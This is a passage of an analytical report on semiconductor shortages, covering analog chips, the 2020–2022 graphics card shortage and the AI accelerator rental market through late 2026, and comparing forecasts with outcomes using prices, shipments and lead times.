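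Texas Instruments, the largest maker of analog chips, went through the same cycle at different times in three markets. It told analysts on its October 2024 earnings call that its personal electronics sales had peaked in the third quarter of 2021, its industrial sales a year later, and its automotive sales outside China a year after that (Texas Instruments, 2024). Sales peaks are an imperfect measure of when a shortage ends. When the company was short of capacity in 2021 and 2022, it gave priority to industrial customers and car makers, so the early peak in personal electronics partly reflects rationing.

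Lead times were a late signal for analog chips too. Texas Instruments' industrial sales had already peaked when Jabil reported, for the fourth quarter of 2022, that many of its chips took 52 weeks or more to arrive. Texas Instruments told analysts in January 2024 that it knew what customers ordered but not how much they had in stock. Its sales for personal electronics had fallen by 30–40%, more than the markets for phones and PCs had shrunk, so it inferred that customers were using up inventory (Texas Instruments, 2024).

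### One date for several shortages

The table compares the main predictions with two outcomes, the glut in PC and memory chips by mid-2022 and the recovery in supply of most car chips by mid-2023.

| Forecast | Predicted timing | For PC and memory chips | For car chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbins, April 2021 | Steady improvement until April–October 2022 | About right | About a year too early |
| Gartner, May 2021 | Normal by the second quarter of 2022 | Right | A year too early |
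| Su, September 2021 | Easing in the second half of 2022 | Slightly late | Right about easing, but the shortage continued |
| IDC, September 2021 | Balance by mid-2022 | Right | A year too early |
| Gelsinger, October 2021 | Balance in 2023 | At least half a year late | Right |
| Deloitte, late 2021 | Balance by early 2023 | About half a year late | A few months early |
| Morningstar, December 2021 | End around 2024 | More than a year late | Roughly half a year late |
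| Gelsinger, April 2022 | End in 2024 | About a year and a half late | At least half a year late |

Gelsinger's claim in October 2021 that the shortage was at its worst is just as hard to score. It was right for car makers, whose losses peaked at 3.5 million vehicles in the third quarter of that year. But lead times peaked three months after his claim in Bain's data and seven months after it in Susquehanna's.

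Deloitte came closest to the middle of the range, but it was too optimistic about lead times. It predicted 10–20 weeks by the end of 2022, and the actual averages were about 24 and 27 weeks. The comparison is approximate because Deloitte gave ranges rather than averages, but both averages were above the range it predicted.

A better forecast was possible by spring 2022. On 26 April, three days before Gelsinger's CNBC interview, Gartner (2022) predicted that shortages would gradually ease during the year but that car makers would remain short of components, particularly microcontrollers. This was close to what happened. It required forecasting each market separately, but not a better estimate of construction times than Gelsinger's.

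### Stockpiles and prices afterwards

Some people expected the shortage of older chips to return. In July 2023 S&P Global Mobility warned that the industry had not addressed a "structural lack" of capacity for them. Two months later, TSMC and another foundry were offering discounts on older processes to customers who would commit to larger volumes, according to Edgewater Research's *Analog & Semiconductor Digest* (2023). In late 2024 car companies still worried about a new shortage, but Edgewater thought chip makers were encouraging these fears to support prices and win long-term orders.

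The next problem was a surplus. Texas Instruments (2025) reported that its analog sales fell year over year for eight straight quarters before growing again at the end of 2024. By then its industrial sales had fallen more than 30% from their peak. Bajwa, writing for Reuters in January 2025, traced the slump to stockpiling during the pandemic. The shortage was at least partly due to low inventories rather than the structural lack of capacity it had seemed to be in 2021. Once customers had restocked, existing production lines could make more chips than those customers needed.

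Texas Instruments' chips probably stayed more expensive than their old price trend implied, even after lead times had returned to normal. In January 2024 the company said that its prices had gone back to falling by a low single-digit percentage a year, as they had for the previous 10 or 20 years, but returning to that rate did not undo the increases of 2021 and 2022.

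## The graphics card shortage of 2020 to 2022

Graphics cards also ran short during the pandemic. In September 2020 Nvidia launched the RTX 3080, a gaming card with a list price of $699. Shops soon sold out, and by early May 2021 the card cost an average of $2,235 on eBay, according to *eBay Historical GPU Prices 2023* (2023), in which Tom's Hardware collects its price updates from those years. Gamers stuck at home, scarce wafers and components, tariffs, resellers and Ethereum miners all helped raise the price. A forecaster had to estimate how much each contributed, because they would not all fade at the same time.

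### Overlapping causes

Manufacturers shipped more cards during the shortage than before it. *Graphic Add-In Board shipments Lift-off in Q1’2021* (Dow, 2021) reports shipments of 11.8 million in the first quarter of 2021, 24% more than a year earlier, and TechPowerUp reported 12.7 million in the third quarter, up 26%. The wider chip shortage kept manufacturers from making even more, but cards became scarce because demand had grown faster than output. Dow attributed part of the demand to people who worked and played games at home during lockdowns. Cryptocurrency miners also had a strong incentive to buy cards, because ether rose from $240 in mid-2020 to a peak of about $4,000 in May 2021 (Peddie, *Crypto-mining’s half a billion dollar impact on AIB sales*).

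Component costs and tariffs can explain only a small part of the price increase. Peddie reported that some components had become 70% more expensive since the start of 2021. If such parts made up half of a card's list price and all rose that much, the card would cost 35% more. The RTX 3080 sold for more than three times its list price. Wccftech's *Over 14,000 NVIDIA GPUs Have Been Sold On eBay This Year Alone* names tariffs among the causes, but a tariff adds a fixed percentage and only in the country that charges it.

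Resellers used bots to buy cards as soon as shops had them, then sold the cards at a markup. They took a large share of the profit from the shortage. The markups depended on gamers and miners wanting more cards than shops could supply, and would disappear when shops had stock again.

Comparing two cards gives a rough idea of how much mining raised prices. AMD's most expensive card, the RX 6900 XT, mined no faster than AMD's cheaper ones, so miners had little reason to buy it. Tom's Hardware found that in June 2021 it sold on eBay for 1.9 times its list price, while Nvidia's RTX 3080, a favourite of miners, sold for 2.8 times its list price. If everything except mining raised both prices by a factor of 1.9, mining raised the price of the RTX 3080 by a further factor of about 1.5. This probably understates the effect of mining, because some gamers who could not get an Nvidia card must have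 bought an AMD card instead, which would have raised AMD's prices too.

### The attach-rate method

Jon Peddie Research estimated miners' purchases from the attach rate, the number of graphics cards sold per PC sold. The method assumes that dedicated miners buy cards without buying PCs, so their purchases push the ratio above its trend. If manufacturers sell 100 PCs and 45 cards when the trend is 30 cards, miners must have bought the other 15, or a third of the total. In general,

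miners' share of cards = (actual attach rate − trend) ÷ actual attach rate.

Peddie estimated that miners and speculators bought about 700,000 cards in the first quarter of 2021, worth $500 million and making up 25% of sales. The published ratios point to a larger share. Digital Trends' *25% of the GPUs sold in the first part of 2021* (2021) gives an actual ratio above 45% and a trend of about 30%, which implies a share of at least 33%. Peddie writes that the ratio had dropped to 25% and then jumped to 50%. If 25% were the trend, miners would have bought half of all cards.

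| Actual attach rate | Assumed trend | Miners' share | Cards bought by miners, out of 2.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 34% | 24% | 680,000 |
| 45% | 30% | 33% | 930,000 |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 1,400,000 |

A trend of 34% would nearly reconcile the figures. Peddie gives this ratio for 2014, before the previous mining boom, so the mismatch may only be due to loose rounding of the trend. But changing the trend by four percentage points changes the estimate by more than a third.

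Peddie's total of 2.8 million cards includes only high-end and midrange desktop cards. Manufacturers shipped 11.8 million cards overall that quarter, so miners bought 25% of the cards in those categories but only 6% of all cards. Tom's Hardware mistook the 2.8 million for the whole market.

The $500 million is harder to explain. It works out at $714 per card, about a third less than the $1,059 average from Dow's figures for the whole market ($12.5 billion and 11.8 million cards), even though high-end and midrange cards should have cost more than average. Peddie may have used something closer to list prices, since he considered street prices too volatile to value the miners' purchases properly.

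A more serious problem is that the attach rate can rise when people buy fewer desktop PCs. Shipments of graphics cards grew by 7.1% from the previous quarter, but shipments of desktop processors fell by 23.1%. Together these changes lifted the attach rate from 32% to 45% in three months. If desktop processor shipments had stayed the same, it would have reached only 35%. Shipments of all PC processors, including those for laptops, fell by just 4%, according to Jon Peddie Research. The method also counts gamers who put a new card in an old PC as miners, and many probably did this after the RTX 3080 came out.

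Later data suggest that the normal ratio was not stable either. In the first quarter of 2025, more than two years after Ethereum mining ended, manufacturers shipped 9.2 million cards and 17.8 million desktop processors, a ratio of 52%, according to Jon Peddie Research's *PC AIB Shipments Follow Seasonality, Show Nominal Increase for Q4’24* (2025). With a 30% trend, the method would assign 42% of those cards to miners. These totals include cheap cards, so the ratio is not strictly comparable with Peddie's, but the example shows how easily the method can attribute other buyers' cards to miners.

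Peddie's estimate could still be too low. About 20 million GPUs were mining Ethereum shortly before mining ended, according to *GPU Prices leading up to the Ethereum Merge* (2022). At 700,000 a quarter, miners would have needed seven years to buy that many. They already owned some from the previous boom, and the attach rate leaves out people who mined on an ordinary PC. Peddie acknowledged that the model was less precise than in 2017 because of the general shortage. The model was good evidence that something unusual was happening, but a forecaster could not use it to determine whether miners were buying a tenth or half of the cards.

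### Wilson's study of card prices and ether

Another way to measure the effect of mining is to check whether card prices follow the price of ether. *GPU Prices and Cryptocurrency Returns* (Wilson, 2022) did this using resale prices from StockX, an online marketplace that sells only unused cards. The sample covered four Nvidia cards from 3 June to 1 September 2021, with 90 daily price changes for each.

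Wilson's model assumes that miners are willing to pay exactly what a card will earn. If a card's earnings are proportional to the price of ether and miners expect that price to stay constant, a 1% rise in ether's price raises the card's price by 1%. This applies only to cards for which miners are the marginal buyers, meaning the buyers who would drop out if the card's price rose slightly. Those should be the cards with the lowest price per unit of hashrate. Gamers outbid miners for the rest, so the prices of those cards should not depend on ether's price.

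Wilson regressed each card's daily price change on the same day's change in the price of ether. Each coefficient is the percentage change in a card's price associated with a 1% change in ether's price.

| Card | Average price | Multiple of list price | Price per megahash per second | Coefficient, June–September | Coefficient, June–December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3080 | $1,661 | 2.4 | $16.97 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
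| RTX 3060 Ti | $1,027 | 2.6 | $17.05 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| RTX 3070 | $1,103 | 2.2 | $17.85 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| RTX 3090 | $2,308 | 1.5 | $19.05 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

In the first three months, only the RTX 3080 and the RTX 3060 Ti, the two cards with the cheapest hashrate, had coefficients statistically distinguishable from zero. This supports Wilson's hypothesis, but the effect is much smaller than the model predicts. Even for the RTX 3080, ether accounted for only about 8% of the variation in daily prices.

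When Wilson extended the sample to 4 December 2021, the link disappeared for the RTX 3060 Ti and weakened for the RTX 3080. Wilson attributes this to the approaching end of Ethereum mining, which is plausible, but the change for the RTX 3080 is well within the margin of error.

The RTX 3060 Ti is also weaker evidence than it looks. Wilson's table gives it almost the same hashrate as the RTX 3070 but 25% less daily revenue. At the listed revenues, a miner would have needed 185 days to pay off an RTX 3060 Ti and between 141 and 159 days to pay off any of the other three cards. If the revenue figure is right, the RTX 3060 Ti was the worst buy of the four for miners, and the model cannot explain why the card's price followed ether's.

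Same-day changes probably miss most of the effect as well. Tom's Hardware observed that card prices usually trailed cryptocurrency prices and moved less sharply. Ether fell by 72% between the start of 2022 and mid-June (Gordon, 2022, *The crash in crypto prices may be good news*). With a coefficient of 0.22, this should have reduced the price of an RTX 3080 by about 24%, but the price fell by 59% between December and June. Better supply and weaker demand from gamers must explain some of the difference, but a forecaster who used Wilson's coefficient to predict the effect of a crash in ether would have predicted far too small a drop.

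### Prices on eBay from 2021 to 2022

The eBay price of the RTX 3080 shows how the shortage developed. All figures come from Tom's Hardware, and the list price used throughout is the original $699.

| Period | Average eBay price | Multiple of list price |
|---|---|---|
| 28 April–12 May 2021 | $2,235 | 3.2 |
| Early June 2021 | $1,978 | 2.8 |
| Late June to early July 2021 | $1,685 | 2.4 |
| November 2021 | $1,720 | 2.5 |
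| December 2021 | $1,783 | 2.6 |
| January 2022 | $1,613 | 2.3 |
| June 2022 | $728 | 1.04 |
| August 2022 | $665 | 0.95 |
| 1–14 September 2022 | $609 | 0.87 |
| October 2022 | $562 | 0.80 |
| November 2022 | $594 | 0.85 |

The series covers a small part of the market. Tom's Hardware estimated that about 30,000 cards sold on eBay in the first quarter of 2021, roughly one for every 400 that manufacturers shipped. Like spot prices for memory, eBay prices show what the most eager buyers paid.

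The first decline, in the summer of 2021, did not last. Mining had become less profitable, and China was closing large mining operations. In early June, Tom's Hardware wrote that cards might cost only 25% more than their list prices by autumn. A month later, it predicted that prices would not return to normal until 2022 at best, because components were still scarce. The second forecast was right. Tom's Hardware reported that ether recovered to a record of about $4,850 in November and that the RTX 3080 was still selling for two and a half times its list price.

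Graphics card prices fell every month in the first half of 2022. In May, Andy Paul, the chief executive of Corsair, which makes parts for gaming PCs, predicted that cards would cost less than their list prices by the end of June (Gordon). On eBay, 14 of the 21 current models did, according to Tom's Hardware. New cards cost 13% more on average, and in mid-September the cheapest RTX 3080 in shops was still $739.

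### The end of Ethereum mining

Ethereum's developers had long planned to replace mining with a system called proof of stake, in which people who put down a deposit of their own ether confirm payments, and nobody needs to race to solve a puzzle. Miners therefore knew that they would eventually lose the main way of earning money with their cards, but they didn't know when.

The expected date of the switch kept moving. In 2021 the Ethereum Foundation expected it in the first or second quarter of 2022 (Wilson). That December the developers postponed the "difficulty bomb", code meant to force the switch by making mining harder, until June 2022 (Fortune, 2021). The eBay updates in Tom's Hardware correctly predicted another delay. In May 2022 Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin expected the switch in August, or in September or October if there were problems, but in June the developers postponed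 the bomb again (Fortune, 2022). They made the switch on the night of 14 September, within Buterin's range.

By then the RTX 3080 had lost 73% of its peak price. It fell another 8% between early September and October, then recovered most of that in November. Even the small drop after the switch had another cause. Nvidia unveiled its next generation of cards in September, and Tom's Hardware found that much of that month's decline came shortly after the announcement.

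The approaching end of mining may have contributed to the earlier fall, because a card bought later had less time to pay for itself. In May 2021 a miner could expect to recover the price of a new card in about 100 days. Tom's Hardware calculated that an RTX 3090 bought on eBay for $2,918 at the end of December earned less than $6 a day and would take at least 486 days to pay for itself. A miner who bought one at the start of January, earned $6 every day until the switch and then sold it for the early September price of $897 would have recovered about $2,430, a loss of almost $500. The actual loss would have been larger, because mining income fell during those months. Anyone who still paid December's prices for mining was betting on another long delay, a higher ether price or a different coin to mine.

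Many people expected card prices to collapse after the switch. Tom's Hardware's *A Close Look at GPU Prices Right Before the Ethereum Merge* described prices as on a precipice and predicted that miners would sell a good part of their roughly 20 million GPUs within a month or two. Prices of some older cards did drop sharply. AMD's RX 5700 XT, which had been popular with miners, fell from $218 in early September to $167 in November. But most of Nvidia's RTX 30 cards became more expensive in November, and Tom's Hardware suggested that shops may have sold their excess stock. A forecaster who waited for the scheduled event would have missed almost the entire decline.

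### Nvidia's glut of 2022

Nvidia had tried to avoid a repeat of its 2018 glut by again selling separate cards for miners and by limiting how fast most of its new gaming cards could mine Ethereum. In 2021 Peddie wrongly predicted that these measures would "inoculate Nvidia against the possibility of another 2018-style crash".

On 8 August 2022 Nvidia (2022) announced that its revenue for the quarter ending in July was about $6.7 billion, compared with the $8.1 billion it had forecast in May. Gaming revenue had fallen by 44% in three months, to $2.04 billion. The company also expected charges of about $1.32 billion, mostly for chips and components it no longer expected to sell. The charges equalled a fifth of the quarter's revenue and accounted for nearly all of the drop in gross margin, from a forecast of 65.1% to 43.7%. Colette Kress, the finance chief, blamed them partly on long-term purchase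 commitments that Nvidia had made "during a time of severe component shortages". Like Cisco in 2001, Nvidia had mistakenly committed to buying supplies for demand that did not last.

The full-year charges came to $2.17 billion, according to NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2023 Results*. Just over half was for supplies Nvidia had agreed to buy but had not yet received. Gaming revenue fell by 27% over the year, from $12.5 billion to $9.1 billion. Some of the excess stock was data-centre chips, particularly for China, even though data-centre revenue grew by 41%.

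Nvidia attributed the fall in gaming revenue to the weak economy and pandemic disruption in China. MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Q2 2023 Earnings Call Transcript* (2022) also lists waning demand from miners among the causes. Revenue from Nvidia's dedicated mining cards dropped from $550 million to almost nothing, but the company reported this separately from gaming revenue. Demand for PCs fell in the same months, so the revenue figures cannot show how much of the decline in gaming revenue came from miners who had bought gaming cards.

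TechPowerUp reported that manufacturers together shipped 6.3 million graphics cards in the first quarter of 2023, 38% fewer than a year earlier. The shortage had lasted a little under two years and, like other cyclical shortages, ended in a glut.

### List prices and performance after the shortage

By the summer of 2022 the RTX 3080 was back near its list price of $699, but on the old price trend a two-year-old card would have been much cheaper. In Tom's Hardware's tests, the RTX 3080 ran games about 42% faster than the RTX 2080, which had cost about the same two years earlier. If performance per dollar had improved by another 42% by September 2022, a card as fast as the RTX 3080 would have cost about $490. The shop price of $739 was 50% higher than that, and the eBay price was 23% higher.

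The next generation did not close the gap. The RTX 4080 launched in November 2022 at a list price of about $1,200, 72% more than the RTX 3080's. The frame rates below are the prices in Tom's Hardware's November table multiplied by its figures for frames per second per dollar.

| Card | Launch year | List price | Frames per second | Frames per second per $100 of list price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 2080 | 2018 | $700 | 82 | 11.7 |
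| RTX 3080 | 2020 | $699 | 116 | 16.6 |
| RTX 4080 | 2022 | $1,200 | 141 | 11.7 |

At list price, the RTX 4080 offered no more performance per dollar than the RTX 2080 had four years earlier. Another 42% improvement would have raised performance per dollar to 23.6, twice the RTX 4080's actual figure.

This comparison exaggerates the slowdown. The trend comes from a single step between two generations, and few people could buy an RTX 3080 at $699 in its first year and a half. Average frame rates also understate the speed of the fastest cards, because the PC's processor limits the frame rate in less demanding games. For AI work, arithmetic speed and memory matter more, and these can improve at a different rate. Buyers could also choose an RTX 3080 instead of the new card. At about $700 in shops, it still offered 42% more performance per dollar than buyers got in 2018, an improvement of about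 9% a year instead of 19%.

Forecasters could also make the opposite mistake and extrapolate the boom. In mid-2021 Dow reported a forecast by Jon Peddie Research that the graphics card market would grow from $23.6 billion in 2020 to $54 billion by 2025. At the rate manufacturers shipped cards in early 2025, each card would have had to cost almost $1,500 for the market to reach that total, compared with $1,059 at the height of the shortage.

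It was unclear in late 2022 whether the higher list prices would last. Nvidia still had old cards to sell, and a cheap RTX 4080 would have made them harder to clear. That reason for high prices would disappear once the old cards were sold. But TSMC had also raised its wafer prices, and Nvidia had seen from two years of resale prices how much some buyers would pay. Either could keep list prices high long after the shortage ended.

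## The shortage of AI accelerators since 2023

Nvidia was still clearing surplus gaming chips when its data-centre chips ran short. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by spring 2023 technology companies were competing for the H100, which Nvidia had only recently begun to ship. Demand for PC and phone chips was weak, so TSMC had wafers to spare, but Nvidia lacked enough advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to turn them into finished accelerators.

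### Packaging and memory in 2023

TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said in September 2023, "It is not the shortage of AI chips" (Shilov, 2023, *TSMC*). The problem was that demand for CoWoS packaging had suddenly tripled, according to TrendForce's *CoWoS Production Shortage, TSMC Expects Capacity Will Catch Up in 1.5 Years* (2023). TrendForce's *Facing CoWoS Shortage, TSMC’s Taichung Plant Joins Capacity Support* (2023) cites industry insiders who thought TSMC could package only 150,000 to 300,000 units a year, over 20% less than customers wanted. If these units are wafers, the lower end is more plausible, because Epoch AI's estimates of monthly capacity at the end of 2023 work out to 156,000–192,000 wafers a year.

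The shortage arose even though TSMC was packaging far more than before. If demand tripled and TSMC could meet just under 80% of it, then it could package just under 2.4 times the previous year's demand.

The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) grew more slowly than computing power in 2023. TrendForce forecast, as reported by TechPowerUp, that the HBM in all accelerators would total 290 million gigabytes that year, nearly 60% more than the year before. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power added each quarter grew roughly sixfold over the same year. Both figures can be right because the H100 has as much memory as the larger version of its predecessor, the A100, but does about three times as many operations per second. With 60% more memory and three times the speed per gigabyte, total computing power grows about fivefold. A new chip generation can therefore ease a component shortage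 even if no new component factories are built.

That could not happen again in 2024, when Nvidia mostly sold the H100 and its close relative, the H200. HBM supply had to grow almost as fast as computing power, much faster than the "30% or more" that TrendForce had forecast.

### Forecasts for packaging

On its July 2023 earnings call, TSMC (2023) said it would roughly double its CoWoS packaging capacity and expected the shortage to ease towards the end of 2024. In September, TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said the shortage would take a year and a half to ease, or until about March 2025. TSMC was planning a $2.9 billion packaging plant, but Liu did not say how much capacity it would add, according to HotHardware's *TSMC Candidly Explains Why It Can't Keep Up*.

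In July 2024 C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, moved the expected end of the shortage later, telling analysts that supply would probably stay very tight through 2025 and that he hoped for relief in 2026. In October he said that TSMC was more than doubling its capacity that year and would probably double it again in 2025, but that this was still not enough.

TSMC expanded about that fast. Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2023 and the end of 2025 imply that capacity grew 2.0- to 2.4-fold a year. Liu's forecast was also close, since by Epoch AI's account packaging was the tightest constraint only until early 2025. But his date was wrong if used to forecast the end of the accelerator shortage, because HBM then became the limit.

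### The price of an hour on an H100

Many AI developers rent accelerators instead of buying them, either from the largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, or from smaller specialists, known as neoclouds. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, has tracked H100 rents since 2023, and the table uses the price history in its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The composite index averages prices across the market and gives hyperscalers the most weight. The contract prices come from a survey and cover the middle half of one-year deals.

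| Period | Composite index ($ per hour) | One-year contract ($ per hour) | Midpoint of contract range |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | – | 2.70–3.40 | 3.05 |
| Second half of 2023 | 6.62 | 2.65–3.30 | 2.98 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 4.77 | 2.20–2.50 | 2.35 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 3.91 | 1.90–2.10 | 2.00 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 3.34 | 1.80–2.10 | 1.95 |
| October 2025 | 2.84 | 1.45–1.95 | 1.70 |
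| January 2026 | 2.82 | 1.50–2.05 | 1.78 |
| March 2026 | 2.80 | 2.00–2.70 | 2.35 |
| April 2026 | – | 2.10–2.70 | 2.40 |

Between October 2025 and March 2026, the contract price rose by 38%, while the composite index fell slightly. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* explains that providers rarely change the price of on-demand rental, which customers can start and stop at will. When demand rises, the capacity sells out at the old price. On-demand H100s were sold out from February 2026, so a forecaster watching the composite index would have seen a stable price at which hardly anyone could rent.

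Later figures come from other indices, which measure short-term rents and are not comparable with the contract series. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports that Ornn, a trading platform for computing power, put the H100 at $3.28 an hour on 7 September 2026, up from $2.69 a month earlier. In mid-October an index of actual neocloud transactions stood at $2.74, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Rents vary even more between sellers than between advertised and actual prices. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) found H100s in July for as little as $1.38 an hour on small clouds and as much as $12.29 from hyperscalers.

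### The glut predicted in 2024

In 2024 several observers thought, with good evidence, that the shortage was over. In February analysts at the bank UBS estimated that the wait for Nvidia's AI chips had dropped from 8–11 months in late 2023 to three or four months. In June David Cahn of Sequoia, a venture capital firm, wrote that the shortage had peaked in late 2023 and that most buyers could now get GPUs fairly easily. In October Eugene Cheah, whose company runs AI models for customers, argued that the market had gone from shortage to oversupply, with H100s renting for $2 an hour instead of $8, and advised readers to rent rather than buy.

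Cheah's advice worked for about a year. The price of one-year contracts fell by another 15% between the end of 2024 and October 2025, so renters were better off waiting. Six months later the price was 20% higher than when Cheah wrote, and many renters could not find any chips to rent.

The forecasts of a glut were based on the H100, which was getting easier to rent, but buyers were already moving to the next generation, Blackwell. In the same month as Cheah's article, Nvidia told analysts at Morgan Stanley that it had sold the next 12 months' production of Blackwell.

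People made the same mistake at the bottom of the market. Crosley wrote in *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (December 2025) that supply had caught up with demand, citing a fall in prices from $8 to about $2.85 an hour and more than 300 new providers. The contract price had already stopped falling, and on-demand capacity sold out within about two months. According to SemiAnalysis, most people in the industry had expected H100 rents to drop considerably as Blackwell chips arrived.

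SemiAnalysis attributes the reversal mainly to demand for AI agents that write software and for image and video generation. Server makers also raised their prices because memory became more expensive, so some cloud companies postponed or abandoned projects. In April 2026 the firm predicted that GPU rental prices were more likely to keep rising than to fall. It helps customers find GPUs and sells price data, so it benefits from interest in the market, but the prediction was right for at least the rest of the year.

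### Ageing and scarcity

The rent on a chip falls as the chip ages, because newer chips do more work for the same money. If price-performance improves by 40% a year, the rent on an old chip has to fall by about 29% a year for the chip to stay competitive, even if computing power is as scarce as before. A forecaster who uses rents to measure scarcity has to remove this effect first.

A one-year H100 contract was priced at $3.05 in the first half of 2023. Ageing alone would have reduced that price to about $1.30 by October 2025 and $1.13 by March 2026, but actual prices were 1.3 and 2.1 times as high, respectively. By this measure, computing power was scarcer in October 2025, when the H100 market was at its lowest, than in early 2023, when it was widely agreed that there was a shortage.

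The result depends heavily on the assumed rate, and 40% is too high for the period before mid-2024. At the 6% a year that Epoch AI found for that period, ageing would have reduced the contract price to about $2.86 by the second quarter of 2024, but the price fell to $2.35. Scarcity therefore eased by almost a fifth in the first year. Cahn and Cheah were right that it eased, but ageing caused most of the later price decline.

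Comparing two generations on the same day avoids having to choose a rate. In September 2026, according to 정, an H100 rented for about half as much as a B200, a Blackwell chip ($3.28 against $6.75). The B200 is about 2.3 times as fast in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training and has more than twice the memory. Renters were therefore paying about a tenth more per operation for the H100, a four-year-old design, presumably because they could not get enough B200s.

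Rental prices for the newest chips are also informative, because ageing can only lower them. Tunguz (2026), in *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI*, reported in April that Blackwell chips cost $4.08 an hour, 48% more than 60 days earlier. In the three months to early December, the price of a B200 rose from $6.38 to $8.92 on Ornn's index and from $5.52 to $6.62 on SemiAnalysis's. Both indices' figures come from Сизов (2026), in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article. Ornn's December price was about a third higher than SemiAnalysis's, but both increases imply that scarcity was growing.

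### Scarcity while supply grows

Supply grew quickly during the shortage. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of newly sold chips has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. It sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Other suppliers were growing too. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the total computing power of Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. The number of chips rose by about 65%, and a shift to faster models accounted for the rest.

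A shortage can persist while supply grows quickly if demand grows faster. Suppose supply and demand at the usual price start out equal, then supply grows 2.5-fold a year and demand grows threefold. Buyers want 20% more than is available after one year and 44% more after two, even though supply is by then more than six times as large. If demand growth then slows to twofold a year, the excess shrinks to 15% after the third year and demand is 8% below supply after the fourth, so a glut can begin while demand is still doubling every year.

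Much of the new supply also never reaches the open market. SemiAnalysis reports that large AI developers reserve most big new clusters for four or five years and renew the contracts on their old H100s, which leaves few chips for anyone else. By spring 2026, customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Some had renewed H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier.

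### Export controls

In October 2022 the US government barred Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China without a licence. Nvidia designed slower versions for Chinese customers, and a year later the government restricted those too. For Chinese buyers this was a supply shock of unknown length, since a change of policy could end it at any time or it could be permanent.

Nvidia treated the loss of Chinese sales as lasting. Colette Kress, its finance chief, warned in August 2023 that a long-term ban would mean a permanent loss of opportunities for American companies. In June 2025 Jensen Huang said that Nvidia would leave China out of its forecasts. A month later the US government agreed to license the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules, so the restriction was not permanent. But Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying it, and sales stayed small, so Huang's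 forecast was still right.

In November 2026 the government also restricted Chinese customers' remote use of advanced chips in other countries. Сизов reports bank estimates that the new rules could cost Nvidia up to $66 billion in sales the next year. Outside China, the rules free up chips. The head of one neocloud estimated that about a gigawatt of capacity might return to the market, which he considered too little to cause a severe glut. Ornn saw a small, one-off dip in on-demand rents. In China, restrictions make chips scarcer, and IntuitionLabs reported in July that black-market prices for restricted Nvidia chips had more than doubled. A forecaster therefore has to decide whose supply to forecast before calling the shock positive or negative.

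### Limits other than memory in late 2026

TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers are in short supply, so logic dies, which were available in 2023, are now a constraint. SemiAnalysis named them in April as one of the main risks to supply. Outbidding phone companies for wafers helps accelerator makers less as accelerators take a larger share of the total.

Buyers also need somewhere to put the chips. Сизов mentions fears that over the next few years manufacturers will deliver more chips than data centres can install and run. Computing power would then still be scarce even though chips were plentiful. Chip prices could fall while the price of renting computing power stayed high, so a forecaster would need to predict the two separately.

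Money may also become a limit. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to borrow or draw on savings to keep expanding. According to Сизов, Nvidia has committed up to $118 billion to supporting its data-centre customers and has promised to buy up to $32 billion of computing power from certain neoclouds if they cannot earn enough. A lack of finance would end the shortage by reducing orders, as it reduced orders from Cisco's customers in 2001.

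### Signs of a surplus in November 2026

The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a "sudden overhang of supply" in November 2026. Its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported that brokers suspected some AI start-ups had rented more than they needed, which would resemble the double ordering of earlier shortages. However, in the spring, when capacity was almost impossible to find, SemiAnalysis had already heard of customers subletting their clusters, so subletting alone does not indicate a glut.

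SpaceX, which rents out part of its large data centres, cut its hourly price for Blackwell chips by 29%, from $15.50 to about $11 (Parekh, 2026, *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*). The new price was still higher than any of the B200 indices, so the cut may mean only that the most expensive seller moved closer to the market price.

The indices may be slow to show a surplus because most of their data come from neoclouds, while hyperscalers do more of their business under long contracts. A B200 price 40% above September's could also have fallen since October. However, the research head of Silicon Data, another index provider, said in early December that he had seen no evidence of weaker demand in the weeks since the new export rules.

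AI companies' revenue is the stronger reason to expect lower rents. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that GPU rents rose in 2026 while the price of tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, plunged because of cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Customers used more AI, but growth in their spending slowed sharply. More efficient software can let a company sell more tokens from each chip, so rents can keep rising for a while as token prices fall, but eventually customers' spending or investors' money has to cover the rent.

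### What long contracts imply

The prices of rental contracts of different lengths imply a forecast of future prices. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared them in October using company disclosures. Prices per megawatt of data-centre capacity were about $40 million a year for deals of three to six months and between $9.7 million and $18.7 million a year for five-year deals. MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve* discusses a claim by John Arnold, a member of Meta's board, that the market is "backwardated", meaning that computing power costs more now than for later delivery.

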